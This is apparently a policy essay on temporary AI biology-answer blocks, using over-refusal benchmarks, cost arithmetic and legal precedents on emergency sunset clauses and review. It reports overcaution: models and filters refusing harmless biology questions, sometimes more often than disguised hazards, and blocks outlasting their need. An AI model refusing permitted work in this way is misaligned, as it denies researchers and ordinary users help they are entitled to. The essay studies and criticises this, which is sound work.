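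It is less clear that Anthropic could have avoided the over-blocking any sooner, since the improvement may have taken until November to build. The test is also poor at detecting a small loss of protection, because a model that refuses 99% of 398 prompts fails to refuse only about four. Marshall and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, where a safety margin may matter most. The experts deliberately placed many of the harmless prompts very close to dangerous material, so a score of 56.7% doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 refuses four in ten ordinary biology questions.

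Two other results bear on whether a developer must give up harmless answers to gain safety. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its refusals of hazardous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered had changed by no more than about two percentage points. In early October, xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Compared with Grok 4.7, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in late October refused about 10 percentage points more of the hazardous prompts and answered about 60 points fewer of the harmless ones. This might still be a sensible exchange for a more capable model, whose hazardous answers would be more dangerous, but Anthropic would have to argue that the additional refusals justified losing so many harmless answers.

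### Hazards that the wording conceals

BioTIER mostly measures whether a model recognises a dangerous question. The expert teams that worried Anthropic in June would be more likely to hide the danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle hidden danger, using 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. One invented task is a bland request for help producing a protein, which can be identified as a toxin only by examining the attached sequence. One routine task openly names a cobra toxin but asks for molecules that would bind to it, as a scientist might when starting work on an antivenom.

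The team ran 16 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times each. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. The two rates were closely correlated across the combinations (r = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so the systems that caught more hazards did so mainly by refusing more tasks of both kinds. Most refusals came from the developer's filter, before the model had reasoned about the task. For example, GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

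A filter that refuses harmless tasks at least as often as dangerous ones does no better than a filter that picks tasks at random. That result is damaging, but the test in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* was designed to be hard. The hazardous tasks were deliberately written without alarming words, while many routine tasks contain terms such as "pathogen". The paper also acknowledges that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. The study comes from two companies with an interest in fewer refusals, LatchBio and American Wetware. In it, American Wetware's Patrick Boyle describes a daily experience "of frustration" with using frontier AI for bioengineering.

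Supporters of wide blocks can also cite this result. If the wording of a request doesn't reveal the danger, a narrow filter will miss nearly every disguised request, while a wide one will catch some by accident. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both sets of tasks. Letting a model examine the data before deciding is more promising. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% before. The improvement is small, and so is the sample, because the filters had stopped so many of the runs.

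A developer that reports only how often its model refuses can't show whether the refusals are useful. Weidener and colleagues use a better measure, Youden's J, which is the share of risky prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. The researchers wrote 47 sets of three nearly identical protein-design prompts, in which only the target protein changes, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism. Among 19 models, Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky prompts.

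The measure is only as good as its definition of a risky prompt. For example, Weidener and colleagues class as dual-use a prompt that asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, so a model gains points for refusing it even though the protein could serve as an antidote.

### Researchers who turn to open-weight models

Some researchers respond to a block by using another model. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick describe a small comparison they made in September. Quick asked how saponin, a soap-like compound from plants, lyses (breaks open) human cells in a clinical sample, and why this works best in a very salty solution. Laboratories use the technique to remove a patient's DNA so that they can identify the remaining microbes.

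Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and so did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick gave the two best open-weight answers 85% and gave the Opus 5 answer 75%. One of the two, from DeepSeek, cost five cents, while the Opus 5 answer cost $2.15. This anecdote covers one question, graded by the person who wrote it, so it can't establish which model is better at biology, but it does show that a blocked researcher could get a competent answer elsewhere for a few cents.

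The substitutes are getting close to the blocked models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 generally scored above Opus 4.8 and below Fable 5 in benchmarks published by its developer, Moonshot. A biologist offered Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's fallback would have had some reason to leave, though by August the fallback was the stronger Opus 5. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by around four months.

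Open-weight models are also far more permissive. The strictest of them refused fewer than half of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate, so these numbers are an upper limit on what a weapon-maker could learn.

If researchers leave for other models, the count of false positives will fall even though the classifier is no better, and the developer may mistake this for progress. The developer should therefore track how many people who used to ask about biology have stopped.

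### A break-even calculation

To weigh these losses against the danger, a developer can work out how much a block would have to reduce the risk of a catastrophe to be worth its cost:

*break-even risk reduction = (harmless requests stopped × average loss per request) ÷ loss from the catastrophe*

The following figures are illustrative, and none of them comes from Anthropic. Suppose a block stops 200,000 harmless requests a day for 59 days, the time between Fable 5's launch and the August update. That makes 11.8 million requests. If each costs its sender five cents, the total loss is $590,000, and if each costs $5, it is $59 million. Suppose also that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The block then breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by about 0.6 in a million at five cents, or 59 in a million at $5. (Fable 5 was in fact online for only about 40 of the 59 days,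 because of the export-control order, so the figures for those days alone would be 0.4 and 40.)

The total cost can vary a hundredfold depending on the average loss per blocked request, which is hard to estimate. Five cents might be right for someone who gets a slightly worse explanation of a blood test, and $5 for a professional who loses five minutes. A few large losses can also dominate the average. If one request in twenty costs its sender $100 and the others cost five cents each, the average is about $5, and a developer that surveyed only typical users would miss nearly all of the cost.

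Even the higher break-even figure looks easy to reach, since 59 in a million is a small probability. But this calculation compares the block with having no block at all, and a developer nearly always has a narrower block available or within reach. Take the invented blocks used earlier to compare scopes, in which a block on all biology stops 96 of every 100 dangerous requests and a block on professional virology, toxicology and molecular design stops 95. Suppose that without any block the chance of a catastrophe over the 59 days would be 100 in a million, and that it falls in proportion to the dangerous requests stopped. Suppose too that the narrower block stops 30,000 harmless requests a day instead of 200,000. At $5 a request, the comparison looks like this:

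| Comparison | Extra cost to harmless users | Risk reduction needed | Risk reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on all biology, against no block | $59 million | 59 in a million | 96 in a million |
| Narrower block, against no block | $9 million | 9 in a million | 95 in a million |
| Block on all biology, against the narrower block | $50 million | 50 in a million | 1 in a million |

The block on all biology is easily justified when compared with no block, but far from justified when compared with a block on virology alone. Almost all its benefit comes from blocking virology, which the narrower block also does, while almost all its harm comes from blocking other topics, such as school biology and blood tests. A developer that reports only the first comparison wrongly attributes the protection from blocking virology to blocking those other topics too.

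The result depends on the average loss. At five cents a request, the last comparison requires a reduction of only 0.5 in a million, and the wider block passes. This is a fair argument for keeping a wide block with good fallback for a short time, since the fallback keeps the loss near five cents. If the developer can't yet enforce the narrower block, it should compare the wide block with the narrowest one it can enforce with its classifier.

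### If the catastrophe is large enough

The most serious objection to this arithmetic is that $1 trillion may be far too low. An engineered pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people, and some people fear worse. If the loss is $100 trillion, every break-even figure falls by a factor of 100. The block on all biology then passes even at $5 a request, because it needs to improve on the narrower block by only 0.5 in a million and does so by 1 in a million. If the loss is large enough, any block on any subject will pass. Anthropic reasoned along these lines in August, when it justified the launch block by saying that the cost of misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

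One reply is that a block can also do great harm, so anyone who counts unlikely disasters should also count the small chance that a block delays a cure. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. Suppose a block delays by 59 days a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year. About 16,000 people would die in the meantime, a loss of $160 billion if one values each life at $10 million. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing such a delay would add $160 million to the block's cost, nearly three times the $59 million in the example.

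This reply applies to blocks on drug design and virology, where research might slow down, but hardly at all to a block on school biology. Even where it applies, researchers can get some of the help elsewhere. And no plausible treatment would do enough good to offset a disaster that might end civilisation.

The probabilities are a deeper problem, because they are guesses. The difference of 1 in a million in the example came from two invented numbers, a starting risk of 100 in a million and a gap of one percentage point between the two blocks. On a test like BioTIER, one percentage point is about four hazardous prompts. The starting risk won't be easy to estimate from better tests of the model either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the biological risk evaluations of eight AI developers and found that models quickly reach the top scores on the published benchmarks, and that it is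 uncertain what those scores imply for real risk. If the loss is enormous, the decision depends on a probability that is too small for anyone to check and that comes from the developer that wants the block.

The argument would also justify far more than its supporters want. Chemistry and programming each have some chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so the same multiplication would justify blocking both subjects, or never releasing the model. Anthropic didn't take the argument that far. It released Fable 5, and two months later reduced its safety margin in biology while still describing the possible harm as catastrophic. It was evidently willing to accept a small risk for the sake of ordinary users, as any developer that releases a capable model must be.

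A risk that nobody can measure may still be real. That is a good reason to block first and investigate afterwards, especially when a new model is much more capable than the last, but only until the investigation has had time to produce results. The possibility of such a risk also doesn't settle how much to block. To decide whether the block should cover requests about blood tests, for example, a developer can run a narrower classifier on past requests.

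So emergency restrictions have to rely mostly on limits to their scope and duration rather than on the probabilities. The formula alone cannot produce an end date, because doubling a block's length roughly doubles both its cost and the risk it prevents. But the alternative to the block changes over time. Once the narrower block in the example is ready, each further day of the wider one costs harmless users $850,000 if each blocked request costs them $5, or $8,500 if it costs them five cents.

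## Setting an end date

When a developer starts a blanket block, it can't know when a narrower one will be ready. Anthropic could not have promised on 9 June 2026 that it would have a better biology classifier by 7 August, but it could have said what would happen if the classifier still wasn't ready by some later date. Setting an end date involves four decisions: whether a date or a condition ends the block, how long the first period lasts, what happens if nobody acts before it runs out, and what the developer must show to renew the block. Governments have tried most of the options, with mixed results.

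### A date, a condition or both

A block that ends when a condition is met follows the reason for the block more closely than one that ends on a set date, and American courts have even read an unwritten condition into an emergency law. The First World War had crowded Washington with government workers, and in October 1919 Congress let a commission control the city's rents for two years, then extended the law twice. When the commission cut rents at the Chastleton apartment house in August 1922, the owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law resting on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change". By then the government needed far fewer workers, and new building had perhaps made homes easier to find. Congress had declared in 1922 that the emergency continued, but the Court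 said that such a declaration, so far as it concerns the future, "can be no more than prophecy".

The court indicated that the law no longer applied in April 1924, but sent the case back for evidence about 1922. Less than a month later, Congress extended the law for another year. In *Peck v. Fink* (1924), the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional basis for that extension and warned that allowing it would let Congress prolong a temporary law indefinitely.

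By the same reasoning, a developer loses its justification for blocking questions about blood tests once its classifier can separate them from toxicology, even if the block's end date is months away. But such a condition only works if someone checks whether it has been met. The Chastleton's owners waited 20 months for a court ruling, and a user whose request falls back to a weaker model has no court to go to.

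One pause in virus research had a set length, but in practice it ended on a condition. In January 2012, after two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments. They lifted it on 23 January 2013, 369 days after it began. By then several governments had settled the terms on which the work could resume. The United States had not, so the researchers told colleagues there to keep waiting.

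In October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to transmit. It set no end date. The pause was to last until the government had a policy for reviewing such work, which took until December 2017. Funding agencies could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security, and the National Institutes of Health let roughly half of the projects it had stopped go ahead. The exemptions made the pause much less harmful, but they may also have reduced the pressure on the government to finish the policy.

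In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous gain-of-function research, to last at least until the White House science office replaced the existing policy. The order gave the office 120 days to do so, and it missed that deadline in September. The deadline applied only to the policy, so the office's delay automatically prolonged the pause. A developer that promises to lift a block "when the new classifier is ready" creates the same problem, because it loses little by being late.

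It is safer to set both a date and a condition, and end the block when either is met. The *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001), a template for American states, works this way. A governor must end a public health emergency once they find that the disease no longer poses a grave danger, and the emergency ends after 30 days anyway unless the governor renews it. For a biology block, the rule might read: "This block ends on 8 August, or as soon as a new classifier stops 95% of our dangerous test requests and no more than 1% of our harmless ones." The percentages are only examples. The developer should fix the test requests in advance, so that it can't make the condition harder to meet by choosing harder ones later.

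Google's restrictions on its Gemini chatbot in 2024 had neither an end date nor a measurable condition for lifting them. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people because it had produced historically inaccurate ones, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943. The company said an improved version would come soon, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested it would take a few weeks. Google began to restore the feature on 28 August, 188 days after the pause began, and at first only for paying subscribers.

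Google also began restricting Gemini's answers about elections by March 2024, as a precaution in a year when many countries were voting. TechCrunch found in March 2025 that the chatbot was still declining many political questions, so the restriction lasted at least a year, past most of the elections that had prompted it. Commercial incentives probably explain the difference between the two restrictions. Customers wanted pictures of people and could get them from a rival, while answering political questions would have brought Google little except complaints. Both cases show how long a block can last after a company has called it temporary, though neither restriction guarded against anything like a bioweapon.

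### The clocks in law

Emergency laws set time limits ranging from days to years, with the shortest applying to confinement. Under the *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, a health authority can quarantine people without notice if waiting would let a disease spread, but it must ask a court to approve the quarantine within 10 days. The court should hold a hearing within another five days but can postpone it by up to ten, so a person might wait 25 days for a hearing. The authority must then show that quarantine is more likely than not to be reasonably necessary. An order lasts at most 30 days, and the authority must meet the same standard for each extension. Arizona has enacted the same 10-day and 30-day limits, according to *State Quarantine Laws*, a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures.

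The World Health Organization's main treaty, the *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2005), contains both a review clause and a sunset clause. Under Article 43, a country may go further than WHO advises, for example by turning away travellers. If this seriously disrupts international traffic, the country must report its reasons within 48 hours. It must also review the measure within three months, but the measure continues even if the review finds no justification for it. Article 15 sets a firmer limit on the non-binding temporary recommendations that WHO issues in an emergency. These expire after three months, though the director-general can extend them by up to three months at a time, and they cannot continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency was declared.

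A firm time limit on one type of measure does not prevent a switch to another type. ASIL Insights (2024), published by the American Society of International Law, describes how the World Health Organization (WHO) moved from temporary to standing recommendations for COVID-19 and mpox. The International Health Regulations impose no time limit on standing recommendations, but the WHO director-general gave both sets an end date.

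The closest of these laws to an AI block is the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms. Article 36, in the European Union's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets the European Commission order the largest platforms and search engines to respond to a crisis. The order must be public and strictly necessary, and can require action for at most three months. The Commission can extend that period by up to three months, but it is unclear from Article 36 whether it could do so twice. The Commission can revoke the order early if the grounds for it no longer exist. The DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* suggests that lawmakers may have added the time limit in response to criticism from civil society groups.

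Laws that grant many powers at once tend to run for longer. Most of Britain's *Coronavirus Act 2020* was to expire after two years, although Parliament exempted a long list of provisions. The House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary provisions, and under section 98 a vote against would have obliged ministers to end most of them within 21 days. In the United States, the National Emergencies Act (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*) ends a national emergency on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.

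| Law | First period | If nobody acts | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model State Act, emergency declaration | 30 days | It ends | 30 days at a time, on the same standards |
| Model State Act, quarantine without notice | 10 days to petition a court, then an order of up to 30 days | The court order ends | Up to 30 days at a time, on the same standards |
| International Health Regulations, Article 43 | Review within 3 months | The measure continues | None needed |
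| International Health Regulations, Article 15 | 3 months | The recommendation ends | Up to 3 months at a time, with an outer limit |
| Digital Services Act, Article 36 | Up to 3 months | The required action ends | Up to 3 months |
| Coronavirus Act 2020 | 2 years, with a vote every 6 months | Most provisions end | Up to 6 months at a time |
| National Emergencies Act | 1 year | The emergency ends | 1 year at a time, without limit |

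These periods seem to depend partly on how much harm a measure does and partly on how quickly the facts can change. A person in quarantine suffers badly and may prove healthy within days, so the court reviews the order every month. An AI block with a good fallback does much less harm, which would justify a longer period, but classifiers can improve within weeks.

### The length of the first period

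Anthropic's biology block is the best available evidence on how long it takes to narrow a blanket restriction. Anthropic narrowed it 59 days after launch, so a first period of 60 days would have been just long enough.

A 30-day period would have ended on 9 July, probably with the work half done. Anthropic would have had to renew the block before anyone expected it could be narrowed, and people who approve an obviously necessary renewal may pay less attention to the next one. A 90-day period would have ended on 7 September. If Anthropic had used all of it, the wide block would have lasted 31 days longer than it did. Under the invented figures used earlier for over-blocking, those 31 days would cost harmless users about $26 million at $5 a blocked request, but only about $264,000 at five cents. A developer with very good fallback therefore has a reasonable case for 90 days.

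This is weak evidence because it comes from a single, unusual case. Anthropic might have finished the biology work sooner if it had not also had to deal with the export-control order, and a smaller developer might need longer. But 60 days need not be an accurate forecast of how long the work will take, because at the end of the first period the developer only has to narrow the block or explain why it can't.

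Blocks that arise in other ways need different time limits. A developer that responds to an incident may have to act within hours and with poor evidence. It could follow the quarantine rule and give itself 10 days to write a full finding of necessity, then 30 days before the block expires. The same rule would suit a government order. The US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June. Under a 10-day limit, it would have had to justify the order to a court by 22 June.

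Six months seems a fairer period for the part of the biology block that remained after August, because another two months of retraining would not remove the reason for it. Progress toward lifting it depends mainly on enrolling vetted researchers and on what rival models can do, and both change more slowly than a classifier's error rate. A six-month period starting on 7 August 2026 would end on 7 February 2027.

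Whatever the length, the developer should state the end as a calendar date, so that millions of users don't have to work out a date that lawyers could dispute. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) counts a technical two-month lapse in 2018 in an emergency concerning Iran's oil industry, because one president extended it for a year in January 2017 and his successor did not renew it until March 2018. But both notices appeared within the 90 days before the emergency's mid-March anniversary, as the statute requires, so it is arguable whether the emergency lapsed at all.

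### Expiry into a narrower block

Any automatic end date faces a serious objection. If a block expires too early, a single answer might help someone start an epidemic, which nobody could undo, while a block that expires too late means that many people lose a little time or get a slightly worse answer. The safety team might also miss the date because it is busy with an attack, and the block would then lapse during that attack. If the date is published, a weapon-maker could simply wait for it.

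These are good reasons not to let a block expire with nothing to replace it, but they are much weaker if a narrower block takes over. The developer writes both a wide rule and a narrow rule at the start, and on the end date the system switches to the narrow rule unless the developer has renewed the wide one. For Fable 5, the wide rule would have covered almost all biology, and the narrow rule would have covered virology, toxicology and molecular design. If everyone at Anthropic had forgotten the date, the model would have started answering questions about blood tests and school biology, and a weapon-maker who had waited for the date would have gained almost nothing.

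Anthropic's August update amounted to such a switch, except that the company decided on it only when the new classifier was ready, and users could not have known in June that it would happen.

The classifier for the narrower block may not exist when the date arrives, so the developer needs a successor that it could run with the tools it has on the first day. It could raise the threshold of its existing classifier, which takes no retraining. In the invented example at the beginning, raising the threshold from 20 to 50 unblocks 5,500 of every 10,000 biology requests and lets through one more of the ten harmful ones. Or it could keep the threshold, answer requests outside the named subjects, and have staff check the traffic afterwards. Both options are cruder than a retrained classifier, and a developer may conclude that even one more harmful request is too many. It can then renew the wide block,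 but it has to say so and show the test results behind its decision.

A deadline could also tempt a developer to release a poor classifier just to avoid the embarrassment of renewing the restriction. Tying the end of the restriction to published error rates reduces this risk, because outsiders could see if the new classifier had failed the developer's own test.

Governments often replace an expiring measure with another. A provision of the Coronavirus Act that let coroners hold inquests into COVID-19 deaths without a jury was due to end on 24 March 2022, but its permanent replacement was not ready. The UK government's *14th Coronavirus Act report* (2022) says that ministers extended the power for up to six months to prevent a gap, and that the replacement took over on 28 June. The replacement had its own two-year limit, which a minister could extend. Similarly, when Google restored Gemini's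 ability to generate images of people, it continued to block realistic pictures of identifiable individuals, pictures of children, and very violent or sexual scenes.

The method can be abused, since a successor may be no narrower than the measure it replaces. The Brennan Center records that a US emergency concerning Russian uranium expired in June 2013, a year after the president had declared a new one that protected the same property. Continuing the protection may have been sensible, but the new emergency did not narrow it. A successor to an AI block should allow a stated share of the harmless requests that the original blocked, perhaps at least half, and have its own end date.

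An end date can also apply to the wrong instrument. Fowler (2021), in *Coronavirus Act renewal*, counted 513 sets of British regulations that ministers had made in response to the pandemic. Only 26 of them, or 5%, were made under the Coronavirus Act. The rules on lockdowns, face coverings and self-isolation rested mainly on a 1984 public health law with no sunset clause, so the Coronavirus Act's well-known sunset did not cover the restrictions that most people felt. AI developers also have overlapping tools. If a developer retires a wide biology classifier but has meanwhile trained the model itself to refuse the same questions, users will notice no change. The end date should apply to the restriction, whichever tool enforces it, and the developer should check that the restriction has ended by sending the model the same set of harmless questions before and after that date.

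### What renewal requires

The oldest American national emergency still in force concerns Iran. President Carter declared it on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have continued the emergency ever since. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it in November for a 48th year. The notice gives two reasons, neither of which describes an emergency in the ordinary sense: relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", and the countries are still carrying out agreements they made in 1981.

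The National Emergencies Act makes it easy for a president to renew an emergency. The president only has to publish a notice and send it to Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary, and the section on renewal requires no evidence. The same section requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* notes that in practice both houses appear to treat the vote as optional. Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. Since 1985 it has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency over the president's objection takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

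Renewal can also turn a temporary power into a permanent one. When Congress expanded surveillance powers in the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it gave 16 sections an end date. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two to 31 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. Those two covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records. The 14 permanent sections may show that sunsets fail, or that those powers passed a four-year trial. The history of the other two suggests that the end date mattered. The government had used the business-records section to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, and the section's expiry in 2015 helped force Congress to end that practice. Both sections lapsed in March 2020.

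Britain formally required more of its ministers. Fowler reports that the Commons renewed the Coronavirus Act's temporary provisions by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. Rules capped the debate at 90 minutes, and the Speaker allowed no amendments, so members could only keep all the temporary provisions or none. A parliamentary committee later criticised this "take it or leave it" choice, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*. The committee also complained that the government had never explained why it chose a two-year sunset.

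Still, the prospect of the votes had some effect. By October 2021 ministers had ended 13 provisions early, partly to reassure members that they were not keeping powers they didn't need. They also had to publish a report on the status of the provisions every two months, which made unused powers harder to defend. A developer could make the same approach more effective by deciding separately for each subject whether to renew its block, so that the danger of virology could not be used to justify blocking school biology as well.

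The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter limit in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A government could act alone for a week or so, and a simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would need 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that and 80% from then on. Ackerman expected that a real and lasting threat would still persuade nearly everyone, while a doubtful one would lose support as the required majority rose. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and each later one needs 60%.

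Under Ackerman's proposal, a fifth of the legislature could end a measure that the country still needs. The proposal may also be a weaker check than it seems. Of the members who voted on the Coronavirus Act, 93% supported renewal the first time and 86% the second, so even Ackerman's highest required majority would not have stopped it. Requiring a rising majority helps only if there is an organised opposition, which is rare within a company's safety team.

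In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule questioned the common belief that emergency powers work like a ratchet, with each crisis leaving the government more powerful than before. They argued that supporters of this view had not explained why powers should only grow, when legislatures, courts and voters can all reverse them. Americans' civil liberties had generally recovered after wars and often grown. If Posner and Vermeule are right, rising hurdles would make it harder to deal with a long emergency, with little benefit.

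The cases here support both sides. The Iran emergency and the 14 permanent sections of the Patriot Act look like a ratchet. But the bird-flu pause and the 2014 gain-of-function pause both ended, ministers gave up some of their pandemic powers, and Anthropic narrowed its biology block though no rule required it to. Posner and Vermeule seem right that restrictions do not always grow. They have less to say about restrictions that last too long because they harm few of the people who could end them. American sanctions mostly affect foreigners, who cannot vote for Congress. A biology block affects a small share of a developer's customers, so the greater danger for AI is that restrictions will stay in place through neglect, not that they will keep growing.

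Neglect needs a different remedy from Ackerman's. A developer has no legislature, but it can require more evidence for each renewal and make each period shorter. Suppose that Anthropic's June block had run for 60 days and that its new classifier had failed. To renew the block until 7 September, the company would have had to meet the same standard as on the first day, based on the facts in August. It would have published how far the new classifier fell short and explained why raising the threshold would not work instead. To renew again until 7 October, it would also have had to unblock at least one subject, such as school biology, and get approval from someone outside the team that ran the block.

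An absolute time limit, with no further renewal, would be simpler than a steadily rising burden of proof and harder to evade openly. But if the danger were still real on the last day, the developer would have to lift a safeguard it believed in or break its own rule, and it would probably break the rule or rename the block. The World Health Organization's move to standing recommendations shows that even a treaty's outer limit may only change the form of a measure. A rising burden of proof would let a block continue if it were still needed, and would be hard to meet with a notice as short as the one that continued the Iran emergency.

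## Reviewing and renewing a block

Requiring evidence for each renewal achieves little if the people who imposed a block also judge the evidence. They know the subject best, but they have the strongest reasons for caution. So someone else should review the block soon after it starts and then at set intervals, and the team that wants to keep it should have to prove its case each time. US quarantine law contains a detailed procedure of this kind. Governments and companies tried other kinds of review during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some failed in ways an AI developer could easily repeat.

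### The federal quarantine rules

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, can confine a person it reasonably believes has a dangerous infectious disease. Sections 70.14 to 70.16 of its regulations set out the procedure it must then follow.

Under section 70.14, CDC must give the person a written order that sets out the factual basis for its belief. According to FindLaw's copy of the section, CDC must also explain in the order that it will reassess the order within 72 hours, how to request a medical review, and what the penalties are for disobeying.

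The reassessment is automatic. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory reassessment of a Federal order for quarantine, isolation, or conditional release* (2017) bars the official who issued the order from conducting the reassessment. The reviewer must review all the records behind the order, consider any new information and decide whether a less restrictive alternative would adequately protect the public. CDC must then continue, modify or rescind the order in writing.

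The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical review of a Federal order for quarantine, isolation, or conditional release* lets a person who is still confined ask for a medical review. CDC appoints the reviewer, and the official who issued the order has no part in the choice. The confined person can see the records beforehand, bring an advocate and submit evidence about less restrictive measures. The government pays for a representative for anyone who cannot afford one. The reviewer writes a report with a recommendation, and CDC makes the final decision.

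A developer could adopt each of these duties in some form:

| Duty in the quarantine rules | Equivalent for a developer |
|---|---|
| State the facts behind the order and how to contest it | Publish the finding of necessity, the first review date and the reviewer's role |
| Have a different official reassess it within 72 hours | Have someone outside the team reassess it after three days of real use |
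| Re-examine the whole record and any new information | Give the reviewer the original tests, the classifier's results and the complaints so far |
| Decide whether a milder measure would be adequate | Run a narrower classifier on stored requests and report what it misses |
| Continue, modify or rescind the order in writing | Publish a dated decision, with reasons, for each blocked subject |
| Offer a medical review, with free help for people who can't pay | Let affected researchers put evidence to an independent expert at no cost |

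Three days can be long enough to learn something, because the report that Fable 5 was refusing the word "hello" appeared one day after its launch.

The quarantine rules have weaknesses that a developer should not copy. CDC's *Control of Communicable Diseases* (2017) allows the agency 72 hours after apprehending someone to issue the order, so the reassessment may come six days into the confinement. CDC can also reject its own reviewer's recommendation. Most seriously, the rules schedule no further reassessment after a medical review, and the confined person can then ask for release only by showing significant new or changed facts. This may be tolerable in quarantine, where a person either falls ill or stays well and can point to the result. It would work badly for an AI block, because the developer holds nearly all the facts about its classifier and users cannot obtain them.

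### How much to trust the people who imposed it

A reviewer must also decide how far to defer to the experts who wanted the restriction. The US Supreme Court faced this problem several times during the pandemic. In May 2020 a church asked it to suspend a Californian rule that limited worship services to 25% of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. The Court refused by five votes to four. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, Chief Justice Roberts (2020) reasoned that officials need especially broad latitude when the science is uncertain. At the time there was no vaccine or effective treatment, and people without symptoms could infect others.

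Six months later, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled against New York. The state had limited worship to 10 people in its worst-affected "red" zones and 25 in "orange" ones, while many businesses could admit as many people as they liked. A majority of five said that judges had a duty to make a "serious examination" of the need for such a drastic measure. They noted that the congregations had had no outbreaks, that nearly all of the 26 churches immediately affected could seat at least 500 people, and that New York could have tied the limit to the size of the building. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that the reasons for deferring to officials early in the pandemic had "expired".

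On that reading, courts defer less as knowledge grows. The Regulatory Review's *Religious Freedom or Pandemic Safety?* (2021) relays the simpler explanation that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, whose vote had given the states their majority. New York's limits were also far stricter than California's. Roberts called them "unduly restrictive" but dissented because the state had by then moved the congregations into a zone with milder rules.

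A later ruling helps separate these explanations. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2021), the US Supreme Court suspended California's ban on all indoor worship in the worst-affected areas. Roberts joined the majority this time, and Barrett's arrival cannot explain a change in his vote. But the same order let California keep a 25% cap, much like the one the Court had declined to suspend in May 2020. If growing knowledge had been the main reason for the change, the Court would probably have suspended the cap too. The severity of the restriction seems to explain Roberts's votes at least as well as the passage of time.

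The worship cases are only modest evidence that courts defer less as they learn more, but the principle still makes sense for AI. A safety team deserves the most trust on launch day, when nobody has seen what the public will do with the model. Each month of use gives the team more evidence that it should have examined. But trust should depend on how much is still unknown, and uncertainty can increase again. Justice Stephen Breyer noted in his New York dissent that the state's new daily Covid cases had risen from around 700 at the end of the summer to more than 4,800. A new model or a new kind of jailbreak could similarly justify giving the team more latitude for a while.

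Justice Samuel Alito suggested a useful rule for the burden of proof. He would have let California keep its attendance cap and singing ban at indoor worship services for 30 days. Both would then have lapsed unless the state clearly showed that nothing milder would reduce the spread of COVID-19 at services as much as its rules did in businesses it called essential. No other justice joined him. For a block on an AI capability, "clearly" is too demanding a standard when the harm might be a pandemic, so a developer should have to show only that it probably still needs the block. But Alito's default is right, because the restriction ends unless those who imposed it show that it is still needed.

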